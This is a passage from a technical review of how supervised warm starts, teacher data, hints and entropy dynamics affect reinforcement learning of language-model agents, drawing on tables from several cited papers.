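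Rejection sampling from the student's own rollouts solves only part of this problem. The histories come from the student, but the filter discards every run in which the student made a mistake and didn't recover, so the training data doesn't show how to recover from those mistakes. DAgger adds these examples by having the teacher choose the correct action in states the student reaches.

### Letting the student start and the teacher finish

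*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) measured how far students trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories drift from Claude on coding tasks. It compared embeddings of the students' and Claude's histories at each turn. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. The measurement used only ten bugs.

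They then generated trajectories in which the student starts and the teacher takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns. They kept the attempts that passed the tests and trained only on the teacher's turns. In standard DAgger, the teacher supplies one action at a time, which leaves no finished attempt for a verifier to check. Here the teacher finishes the attempt, so ordinary rejection sampling still works.

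The larger student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct after fine-tuning on 2,000 Claude trajectories. These are its scores after further training.

| Further training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 teacher trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 shared and 961 teacher trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 shared and 2,000 teacher trajectories | 40.0% |
| The same, with the student's turns included in the loss | 31.8% |

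Training on the student's turns as well as the teacher's eliminated nearly all the gain. Training only on the student's own successes sharply lowered the 32B model's score and left a 7B model's roughly unchanged, even though Lauffer and colleagues had removed runs with repeated commands. Pan and colleagues found a similar drop when they added a 32B model's own successes to a teacher's.

The first update on a model's own successes should, on average, raise its success rate, so the harm probably builds up over many updates on the same fixed set. Golubev and colleagues' model did benefit from its own successes, perhaps because it still had to learn the command format, whereas Lauffer and colleagues' student had already learned the basics from Claude.

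*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. Whichever one acts, the student trains on the action the teacher would have chosen. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, and the tasks were 2,338 bugs from SWE-Gym.

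On SWE-bench Verified, this raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 11.2% to 27.3%, compared with 22.9% for SFT on the teacher's successful trajectories. Qwen3-8B rose from 7.7% to 29.8%, compared with 23.4% for the same SFT baseline. GRPO starting from the original models reached only 11.6% and 8.2%, but it used a subset of 293 tasks, so that comparison is uneven.

Training on mixed trajectories also kept the 4B student closer to the teacher when the student acted alone. During SFT on teacher trajectories, the average difference between their token probabilities on the student's histories fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With mixed trajectories, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

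Both projects show that training data covering the student's mistakes produces better agents than teacher trajectories alone, but neither ran RL afterwards. Some of that advantage might disappear after RL, which also trains the student on histories it has produced itself and so could teach some of the same recoveries.

### A 3B seed against a 72B teacher

*Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of warm-start data and ran RL afterwards. Its agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Before its first search, the agent must write a plan that splits the question into ordered sub-questions. It then works through them one by one, reasoning, searching and summarising the evidence. The reward is the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, but an answer with no overlap can still earn up to 0.2 for following the format and keeping the reasoning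 close to the plan.

The researchers first tried to teach planning by RL without any SFT. The same reward led to different results in different models.

| Starting model | Summarising taught first, also by RL | What happened when RL taught planning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | Yes | Entropy fell smoothly from about 0.5 to 0.1, and the reward rose to 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Yes | Entropy started near 0.06 and stayed there; the agent wrote plans but ignored them |
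| Qwen3-4B-Base | Yes | Training was stable for about 50 steps, then entropy surged past 2.5 and the format broke down |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | No | Entropy swung up and down; the reward reached 0.55, then fell to 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | No, both at once | Accuracy peaked at 40.5% around step 100, then fell to 35% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough entropy, stable training and the ability to summarise evidence before RL can teach it to plan. The evidence for each condition comes from only one or two models, so this is a plausible diagnosis more than an established rule. The Instruct model's entropy was so low that its rollouts probably differed too little for GRPO to learn much from comparing them. The entropy explosion in Qwen3-4B-Base is harder to predict from the starting model, because training went well at first.

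Qian and colleagues generated training data for the other models with the one model that learned to plan. It had been through 400 steps of RL, 200 on summarising and 200 on planning. They kept the trajectories that followed the format and reached the right answer. They scored these by the number of searches, the variety of the queries and the share of text spent on summaries, and then sampled from them to get a fixed mix of lengths. Every target model then trained on the resulting 4,500 trajectories with SFT.

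After SFT, eight runs across three model families started RL with entropy between 0.12 and 0.28, and training was stable. This range is above the entropy at which the Instruct model got stuck, so SFT doesn't always lower a policy's entropy. The amount of data mattered little, as the 3B base model finished at 42.3% with 1,500 trajectories and 43.0% with all 4,500.

For three target models, the researchers then replaced the seed's data with 4,500 trajectories from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each cell in the table gives the final score with the 72B model's data first and with the seed's data second.

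| Target model | Simple questions | Multi-step questions | All seven question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 48.5% and 51.0% | 36.2% and 37.0% | 41.4% and 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 51.9% and 54.1% | 40.0% and 40.1% | 45.1% and 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.2% and 53.0% | 39.0% and 39.6% | 43.8% and 45.3% |

Fine-tuning on the 72B model's data gave an average exact-match score 1.4 points lower. It also made RL collapse in multiple runs for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, so the scores for these two models come from the best checkpoint before the collapse. Qian and colleagues argue that a small model can't reliably reproduce the 72B model's style of reasoning, which makes it a poor starting point for RL.

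They call their method self-bootstrapping, but the seed is usually a different model from the target. The exception is Qwen2.5-3B-Base, and even there the seed had 400 steps of RL that the target lacked. The experiment therefore compares a small teacher trained on this exact task and reward with a large, general one. The benefit may have come from that training rather than from the small teacher's similarity to the target.

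The two datasets may also have been filtered differently. The paper describes both as filtered for correctness, but it mentions the quality score and the fixed mix of lengths only for the seed's data. The results give some reason to suspect that this mattered. The seed's advantage was at least 2.2 points on simple questions and at most 0.8 on multi-step ones, where planning is supposed to help. A fifth of the seed's trajectories used a single search by design. If the 72B set had fewer of these, its students would have had less practice at simple questions.

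The collapses are stronger evidence against the 72B data than the scores are, although different filtering could have contributed to them too. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored higher with the 72B teacher's data (45.1%) than with direct RL at its best (40.5%).

### Copying an expert or learning from its criticism

In *Plan Before Search*, data from the large teacher still improved on direct RL. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, however, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a case where imitating a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, made students much worse than they were before training. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy an item that meets a customer's requirements, and the airline and retail part of τ²-Bench, where the agent handles customer requests while following a company's rules.

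The researchers compared imitation with their own method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT). The student attempts each training task 16 times, and the expert reviews every turn. When the expert finds a mistake, it writes a short explanation and a corrected action. The mistake stays in the history, followed by a message that flags it. The student then trains to produce the explanation and the correction, in that order. It also trains on correct turns, at a tenth of the weight. At test time, the student acts without a critic.

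| Student | Environment | Original | Imitating the expert | CAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | WebShop | 43.1% | 19.1% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | WebShop | 42.1% | 16.4% | 62.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | WebShop | 24.3% | 15.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | τ²-Bench | 24.5% | 50.4% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | τ²-Bench | 42.4% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | τ²-Bench | 47.8% | 53.3% | 60.3% |

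The expert completed 53.1% of the WebShop tasks, but the models trained to imitate it kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these models had learned how the expert explores but not when it stops.

A success filter might have prevented this. The paper doesn't say that the researchers removed the expert's failures, which could have been almost half of its WebShop runs. Every successful run ends in a purchase, but a failed run may keep searching until it reaches the limit. The training software also truncated overlong sequences, which could have removed the purchase from some successful runs. The result shows that a strong expert's trajectories can do great damage, but it may not apply to trajectories that have passed a verifier.

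On τ²-Bench, imitation helped all three students and beat CAFT for two of them. Those two did even better when trained on an equal mixture of expert trajectories and CAFT examples, scoring 53.7% and 60.1%. This fits Lauffer and colleagues' finding that a student benefits from both complete demonstrations and help with its own mistakes. The third student, Nemotron, did best with CAFT alone.

Zeng and colleagues tested these warm starts with RL in only one case, Nemotron on τ²-Bench. They ran 300 steps of GRPO from the original model, from the model trained to imitate the expert, and from the CAFT model. The imitation-trained model started RL 5.5 points ahead of the original model and earned more reward in training, but both ended at about the same success rate on held-out tasks. The CAFT model finished about 5 points above both, and it needed only 60 steps to match the best held-out score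 reached by RL from the original model.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that imitation taught patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then reinforced. This would explain why the training reward rose without any benefit on new tasks. But the evidence comes from one model, Nemotron, and 60 held-out tasks. Nemotron was also the only student for which CAFT had already beaten imitation before RL, so one of the Gemma students might have given a different result.

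### When a teacher's data helps

Several warm starts that rescued RL in earlier comparisons used data the model hadn't generated itself, including the expert demonstrations for website tasks and the o3 trajectories for InfoAgent. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that warm-starting a research agent, which writes both long and short answers, on 16,000 filtered trajectories from GPT-5 improved early rollouts and made RL faster. In these projects, the student models lacked skills that RL was slow to find, so demonstrations could help a lot.

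The behaviour a teacher demonstrates can matter more than the teacher's strength. *ASTER* (2026) compares direct RL for a tool-using reasoning agent with RL after several warm starts. Two of the warm starts used public datasets, one generated by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, that consisted mostly of short trajectories with few tool calls, and neither beat direct RL. *ASTER* attributes this to a habit of shallow checking the model picked up from the data and kept during RL. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that SFT on trajectories with fewer than ten tool calls produced agents that searched too little on complex questions.

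The amount of teacher data also matters. In *SPEAR* (2026), Qwen3-4B was first trained on a teacher's answers to part of a mathematics dataset, then trained with RL on the rest. Final scores were highest when 30% of the data went to SFT and declined with larger shares. The paper suggests that too much imitation reduced exploration, but the decline could also be due to having fewer problems left for RL. The task was single-turn, so the best share for an agent could be quite different.

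### Hints that disappear before training

Much of CAFT's advantage came from giving the expert the reference actions and marking criteria, which the student never sees. When Zeng and colleagues withheld them from the expert, success on τ²-Bench fell by an average of 7.5 points. Engineers can also use such information to generate successful trajectories by showing it to the generator as a hint, keeping the attempts that succeed, and deleting the hint before SFT. STaR did this in 2022, using the correct answer as the hint.

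*KBQA-R1* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that answers questions from Freebase, a large database of facts. The agent builds a query step by step, for example by following a relation from a film to its actors or finding what two sets have in common. Each training question comes with a correct query, which the researchers break into a list of actions. At each turn, the prompt includes the next correct action, and the generator writes reasoning that leads to it. The researchers keep trajectories that have the right format and an answer close enough to the reference, measured by F1, which penalises both missing and extra items. They then remove the hints, so the student learns to produce the reasoning and the action from only the question and the database's results.

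On GrailQA, the largest of three question sets, hints raised the share of accepted trajectories from 39.3% to 67.0%. The final F1 scores after RL were as follows.

| Warm start | WebQSP | GraphQuestions | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 47.3% | 75.1% |
| Ordinary rejection sampling | 78.9% | 49.2% | 78.3% |
| Hinted rejection sampling | 83.4% | 53.8% | 86.1% |

Using hints raised the final score by more than the ordinary warm start had raised it over direct RL. On GrailQA, the hinted model scored 80.2% after SFT alone, higher than the model warm-started with ordinary rejection sampling scored after RL.

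Part of the gain could come from more data, because the hinted sets contained 34% to 70% more trajectories. Comparing them with unhinted sets of the same size would show how much the hints improved each example. The hints probably also added questions that the generator couldn't otherwise answer, which would make the sets harder as well as larger.

*KBQA-R1* still uses a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to generate the trajectories for its student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the student generated the trajectories itself, hints could help it succeed on new tasks in something close to its own style, but the experiment doesn't test this.

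Hints don't produce a correct trajectory for every question. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) builds trajectories for a research agent around synthetic plans, filters them and uses them as a warm start for RL. It still had to drop questions that had no correct attempts.

Another risk is that the reasoning still depends on the hint after the hint is removed, as may have happened with Lv and colleagues' bug-specific hints. A generator that picks an action because the prompt revealed it may write a justification that would not lead the student to the same action on a new question.

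## Does the warm start narrow what reinforcement learning can explore?

The warm start can narrow exploration because fine-tuning on successes moves probability towards a small set of attempts, and RL then learns only from what the fine-tuned policy samples. But RL also narrows a policy without any warm start, and fine-tuning sometimes makes more tasks solvable. Most experiments on agents test either RL alone or models trained with both fine-tuning and RL, so they don't show how much of the narrowing comes from the warm start.

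### How imitation lowers entropy

SFT supplies one target token at each point and counts every other token as wrong. The model gives each possible token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$. If the target is $y$, its log-probability changes with the scores as follows:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v=y] - p_v,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for any other token. An update therefore raises the target's score and lowers all the others, especially those of the likeliest alternatives.

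An agent that is equally likely to open with any of four commands has an entropy of 2 bits over that choice. If training adjusted the commands' scores directly with a step size of 1, one update would raise the target command's probability from 25% to 48% and lower entropy to 1.83 bits. A second would raise it to 65% and lower entropy to 1.50 bits. The loss keeps falling until the target reaches 100% and entropy is zero, even if the other three commands would have worked just as well.

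The data can preserve some variety when several trajectories share a history. Ten successful fixes of one bug all begin with the same bug report, for example. If token $v$ comes next in a share $q_v$ of them, the average loss is

$$-\sum_v q_v \log p_v = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the data. The loss is lowest when $p = q$, so the model learns to be as varied as the data. A few turns later, hardly any two trajectories have the same history. Each history then has a single target, and the loss is lowest at zero entropy. On new bugs, the policy will keep more variety than this if it has learned general habits instead of memorising the examples.

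Imitation can also raise entropy for a while. A policy that gives one command 97% probability and three others 1% each has an entropy of 0.24 bits. If it is trained to imitate one of the rare commands, entropy rises to about 1.1 bits as that command's probability reaches 50%, then falls. Trajectories from another model contain more of these low-probability actions than the policy's own samples do, which may help explain why some of the fine-tuned search agents in *Plan Before Search* began RL with more entropy than an instruction-tuned model.

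### Why similar rollouts teach little

GRPO's update for a group of rollouts is, in its basic form, proportional to

$$\sum_i \hat{A}_i \,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

and the scores $\hat{A}_i$ add up to zero. If every rollout contains the same actions and observations, the gradient is the same for all of them and the sum is zero. That remains true if a flaky test gives some of them a reward of 1 and others 0. RL can only learn from differences in what the agent did.

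Suppose an agent usually edits the code straight away, but reproduces the bug first in 20% of its attempts. In a group of ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one reproduces the bug first. If fine-tuning cuts that share to 1%, the chance drops to 10%. The earlier formula for searching and guessing shows that the average update towards a better method is proportional to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of attempts that use it, so the update becomes about 16 times smaller. The agent could still learn through RL that reproducing the bug first works better, but it would need many more rollouts.

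### Does reward have to be paid for in entropy?

In May 2025, Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple curve to the relation between entropy and performance during RL:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

$R$ is the score on validation problems, $H$ is policy entropy in nats, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. The score reaches its maximum, $b - a$, when entropy falls to zero. Cui and colleagues tested 11 models from four families on reasoning problems, using three RL algorithms. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, 73% of the total drop in entropy and 76% of the total gain in score had occurred. A curve fitted to the first 36 updates predicted the scores over the next 200 to within about one percentage point.

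For example, let $a$ be 10 points and $b$ be 50. The score is 22.8 at an entropy of 1, 33.5 at 0.5 and 40 at zero. A warm start that lowered entropy from 1 to 0.5 along this curve would leave RL only 6.5 points to gain instead of 17.2, but the final score would still be 40. Under this formula, a warm start can lower the ceiling only if fine-tuning changes $a$ or $b$. It may well change both, in either direction, because the constants seem to depend on the model and the data.

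The same paper explains why entropy falls. To a first approximation, one RL update of size $\eta$ changes it by

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h),\, A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better an action turned out than expected. If an agent already prefers a command and the command works, RL makes it still more likely and entropy falls. If only a rare command works, reinforcing it evens out the odds and entropy rises at first. The covariance stayed mostly positive in Cui and colleagues' runs, so entropy kept falling.

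The first SFT update on a model's own successes is a policy-gradient step, so it should also lower entropy if the actions the model already prefers are the ones that tend to succeed.

*Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) tracked the covariance token by token over 50 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that a small fraction of tokens dominated the total. Large updates add another effect. In an idealised update that *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) analyses, entropy also changes by

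$$-\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\big[\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Cov}(A^2, \log \pi_\theta)\big].$$

If all actions start out equally likely, both covariances are zero, but the variance of the advantages still pulls entropy down.

Cui and colleagues' curve describes RL without any attempt to control entropy, so the trade-off it shows between entropy and score isn't fixed. They showed this with KL-Cov, which penalises changes to the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the guide to running their code, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did at its plateau. It also raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. Under the original curve, higher entropy would have meant a lower score.

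Training settings can also change entropy. GRPO normally uses clipping to limit how far one round of training can raise or lower a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the limit on decreases raises entropy, while the limit on increases lowers it. Two runs can therefore have different entropy curves because their clipping limits differ. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links a deeper entropy collapse to worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

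### How pass@1 can rise while coverage falls

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measures more directly whether a policy can still find solutions. Suppose a model solves one task in 50% of attempts and another in 5%, and training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero. Averaged over the two tasks, pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 47.5%, while pass@100 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

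| Attempts per task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The trained model does much better when it gets only one attempt, but worse when it gets three or more. If this training were a warm start for RL with groups of ten rollouts, the share of groups containing both successes and failures would fall from 99.8% to 40% on the easier task and from 40% to zero on the harder one, leaving RL with less to learn from.

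A language model's success rate on a task hardly ever falls to exactly zero. If the rate on the harder task had dropped to 0.1%, there would be only a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so the task would usually look unsolvable in a benchmark. RL could still recover it, but would need about 1,000 rollouts for each success.

### Base models against finished ones

In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (October 2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues looked for this pattern in agents. They tested 14 pairs of open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. Each pair was a base model and its finished version after all further training. The models attempted each task up to 128 times in three benchmarks. BFCL and ACEBench test the use of software tools, and WebShop is the simulated online shop from *Beyond Corrected Actions*.

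Base models don't produce tool calls in the usual format, so Oh and colleagues gave them a plain-text prompt that described the tools but contained no solved tasks, and a program that converted their replies into commands. With this help, the base models often outperformed the finished ones when given enough attempts. For the largest Gemma pair, with 31 billion parameters, the 500 WebShop tasks split as follows.

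| Outcome of 128 attempts | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 0% | 26.0% |
| Some succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| None succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The finished model is far more reliable than the base model, but it never solved 44% of the tasks. When each model had more than about three attempts per task, the base model solved more tasks. The smallest Gemma pair was an exception, as the base model had still not caught up after 128 attempts per task.

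Oh and colleagues summarise such comparisons in a measure they call the sharpening tax. For $K$ attempts, they first calculate how much a policy gains from retries:

$$S(K) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(\text{pass@}K - \text{pass@}k\big)}{(K-1)\,(1-\text{pass@}1)}.$$

The tax is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the finished model's. At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

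A positive tax doesn't necessarily mean that coverage has fallen. Suppose training raises the success rate on every task from 5% to 95%. With 64 attempts, $S$ falls from about 0.27 to 0.02, which gives a tax of 0.25, even though pass@64 rises from 96% to nearly 100%. Oh and colleagues recognise that a tax can come from lost coverage or from needing fewer retries, and they separate the two in a further analysis. The 36 cases therefore show that retries became less valuable, while the WebShop results for the 31B pair show that coverage fell.

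The comparison can't isolate the warm start, because the finished models went through undisclosed mixtures of SFT, preference training and RL. The base and finished models also used different prompts, although Oh and colleagues found that the base models' prompt lowered the finished models' scores on average. They switched off extended reasoning in the finished models to keep the compute per attempt similar. When they turned it on for two pairs, the finished models improved, but the base models still caught up over many attempts.

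### RL narrows on its own

Oh and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL alone on two puzzles. In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, and in FrozenLake it crosses a slippery grid. They used GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that judges actions with a learned estimate of future reward. They also tested a version of each that sampled more randomly on tasks the agent kept failing and less randomly on tasks it usually solved. The scores are averages over five runs.

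| Training | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| PPO, adjusted sampling | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 77.8% |
| GRPO, adjusted sampling | 39.1% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% |

Coverage fell in every run type although there was no new SFT stage. Part of the drop in FrozenLake may come from fewer lucky wins, because a poor player on a slippery grid will sometimes slide to the goal if it tries 128 times. Sokoban is deterministic, so the agent can't win through random slips there. Adjusted sampling recovered much of the lost coverage and also improved pass@1, which suggests that some of the narrowing comes from how engineers usually collect rollouts.

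In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed the behaviour behind such losses. They trained small Qwen2.5-Instruct models by direct RL on the same two puzzles, on a choice between two gambles and on WebShop. In the gambling task, the agent at first reasoned in varied ways about which option to choose, but later repeated the same phrases whatever happened. They called this an "Echo Trap", in which RL keeps reinforcing a pattern that once earned a reward until the agent produces little else.

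The spread of rewards within a group often fell before the average reward did. When Wang and colleagues ran PPO on FrozenLake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not fall until step 90. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse. On WebShop, the agents started with high rewards and improved without collapsing. So a narrow policy after RL is only weak evidence that the warm start narrowed it.

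### SFT can also widen coverage

Evidence from mathematics suggests that SFT and RL can have opposite effects. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) compared four public models at each of three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters): a base model, one trained with RL, one trained with SFT on reasoning from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and one trained with SFT and then RL. Each model answered each competition problem 256 times. The researchers grouped answers that shared enough short strings of characters and counted the groups.

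RL sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong answers, whether it started from the base model or the fine-tuned one. It also reduced the number of distinct correct answers. SFT increased the variety of correct answers but left many wrong ones. The 7B models showed the same pattern on short programming problems. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that SFT adds new routes to a solution and RL then removes bad ones, which would explain why engineers run SFT before RL.

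They also sorted individual sentences of reasoning into 2,000 types and ranked the types by how often each model used them. After RL, usage fell about 2.5 times as steeply down the ranking, because the reasoning was concentrated in fewer types. After SFT, it fell about a third as steeply, because the reasoning was spread over more of them.

These results are weak evidence about fine-tuning a model on its own successes, because the fine-tuned models had learned from a stronger teacher. Different organisations had also trained the models on different data, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of SFT against RL. Counting distinct answers also favours models that are right more often, since a model that is right 200 times out of 256 has more chances to produce different correct answers than one that is right 20 times. The count may also treat two long solutions as distinct when they follow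 the same idea in different words.

Golubev and colleagues' bug-fixing agent is closer to a normal warm start. Its pass@10 rose by 12 points after it trained on its own successes. Correcting its command format on all tasks at once could raise its success rate on some bugs from one in 1,000 attempts to one in ten. The same training could make other solutions rarer, but pass@10 would mainly reflect the gains.

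### Entropy can mislead about agents

Part of the drop in entropy after a warm start can be useful. An agent that stops producing many kinds of malformed command has lower entropy, but it hasn't lost any way of solving the task. An engineer therefore can't safely conclude from low entropy alone that RL has no room to explore.

In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 agents of 1 to 7 billion parameters on household tasks described in text, on WebShop and on search questions. Entropy fell quickly at the start of RL as the agents learned to write valid actions. It then rose sharply, subsided and rose again, sometimes several times in one run. During the surges, the agents repeated sentences and invented product features.

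Li and colleagues trace the surges to the similarity of successful and failed attempts. A failed shopping trip may consist mostly of the same steps as a successful one, so when RL makes the failure less likely, it can make the success less likely as well. They show that the average log-probability of a group's rollouts changes in proportion to

$$\sum_j A_j c_j,$$

where $A_j$ is the score of rollout $j$ and $c_j$ measures how strongly a push on that rollout moves the whole group. With two successes scoring +1 and two failures scoring −1, the scores balance. But if $c_j$ is 1 for the successes and 2 for the failures, the sum is −2, and the group as a whole becomes less likely. Probability then spreads to unusual outputs and entropy rises. The attempts become more varied, which weakens this interference and lets the policy settle until its attempts are alike again.

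Experiments with an extra training objective support this explanation. The objective made successes and failures more distinct inside the model, which smoothed the surges and improved most scores. With the 1B Llama model on WebShop, ordinary GRPO ended at a 0% success rate, while GRPO with the extra objective reached 79.7%.

The Llama models couldn't produce valid actions at first, so Li and colleagues trained them on existing agent data before RL. This warm start shortened or removed the initial fall in entropy, because much of it had already happened, but it didn't prevent the later surges. The run that collapsed to zero had this warm start. The Qwen models went straight into RL and didn't collapse in this way, although differences between the model families could explain that.

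*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) attributes sustained growth in agents' entropy to another cause, uncertainty about what happens over many turns. A tool may return an error or an unfamiliar page, and the agent then has to continue from text it would have been unlikely to write itself. High entropy in that situation can reflect confusion as much as useful exploration.

The paper also describes an experiment resembling a warm start on very little data. While training Qwen2.5-32B to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, the researchers saved the agent's few early successes and kept retraining on them during RL. The agent overfitted to these examples, entropy collapsed and exploration stalled. Results improved when the researchers gave the saved successes little weight at first, gradually increased that weight and left out tokens that were driving overconfidence. The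 same approach, combined with a temporary bonus for using tools, raised the success rate of a 1.5B agent on WebShop from 56.8% to 77.5%.

This suggests that the danger comes from repeating a handful of early successes, not from learning from successes in general. The paper also argues that warm starts make RL more stable but limit how well it can discover strategies outside the fine-tuning data. The replay experiment is consistent with that claim, but it took place during RL and didn't test a separate SFT stage.

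Entropy can even stay high while the agent ignores its task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. If $X$ is what the agent has seen so far and $Z$ is its reasoning, the total variety of its reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

$H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies on a single input, which is what ordinary entropy monitoring tracks. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input.

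Suppose an agent faces four equally common kinds of bug and picks at random from four stock opening sentences. Its entropy on each bug is 2 bits, and the mutual information between the kind of bug and the opening is zero. A second agent that always uses the one opening suited to each kind of bug has zero entropy on each bug and 2 bits of mutual information. A monitor that measured only entropy would rate the first agent as healthier, even though its openings don't depend on the bug.

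To estimate mutual information during training, Wang and colleagues check how well the model can match a piece of reasoning to the input that produced it. Generic reasoning fits every input in the batch about equally well. In their runs, mutual information declined before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. A correlation of +0.39 is only moderate, so mutual information can serve as a warning sign but can't replace testing the agent.

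Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to tasks where every attempt earns about the same reward. RL can learn almost nothing from these tasks, but other terms in the training objective, which keep the policy varied or close to its starting point, still change it. Because those terms don't depend on the task, they gradually make the agent's responses to different tasks more alike. Training on the tasks with the most varied rewards raised a 3B model's PPO score on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, though the same filter lowered its GRPO score on FrozenLake by three points.

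A warm start can give the agent more tasks with mixed results, which strengthens the useful signal. But it can also teach the agent stock phrases that fit any task, particularly if one teacher wrote all the examples. *RAGEN-2* doesn't compare agents with and without a warm start, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

Practical experience also favours reading entropy alongside test scores. *What Broke & Why* describes one run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy rose and fell repeatedly, and others in which the model learned productively at low entropy.

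### Separating the two causes

Comparing the original model with versions trained by SFT alone, RL alone, and SFT followed by RL would show where coverage is lost. Each model would attempt the same unseen tasks many times, with the same prompt and sampling temperature.

| Comparison | What a fall in pass@k at large k would indicate |
|---|---|
| Original model to SFT | The warm start narrows the policy |
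| Original model to direct RL | RL narrows the policy without help from the warm start |
| SFT to SFT followed by RL | RL narrows the warm-started policy |
| Direct RL to SFT followed by RL | The warm start leads to lower coverage in the end |

The last row matters most to someone choosing a training method. If SFT loses some rare solutions but keeps RL from collapsing early, the full pipeline could still end with better coverage than direct RL. The earlier comparisons with and without a warm start mostly report pass@1, so they can't show whether it does.

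Rarer solutions take more attempts to detect. The chance that all 128 attempts fail is 28% for a task the policy solves 1% of the time, and 88% for one it solves 0.1% of the time. Researchers would also need to sample the original model twice, because some tasks will appear to have been lost even when nothing has changed. If the model's true success rate on a task is one in 128, a second set of 128 attempts will contain no success 37% of the time.

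Researchers could test whether the source of the data matters by running the warm start on the model's own successes and, separately, on a teacher's. Matsutani and colleagues' results give a reason to expect that it does. Finally, they could track the tasks whose solutions became rare after SFT and see whether RL brings those solutions back. If the solutions return within the planned number of rollouts, the narrowing was temporary. If direct RL learns to solve those tasks and the warm-started run doesn't, the warm start has made them harder to learn.

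## How long should the warm start last, and can its value be judged before reinforcement learning?

A warm start has to last until the policy earns enough reward for RL to learn from, but it should often stop before the policy's pre-RL score peaks. Pass@1 is a poor guide to when to stop, because extra SFT can raise it and still lower the score after RL. Two other measurements predict the final score much better in mathematics, but the evidence for them on agents is limited and partly contradictory.

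### When the higher score loses

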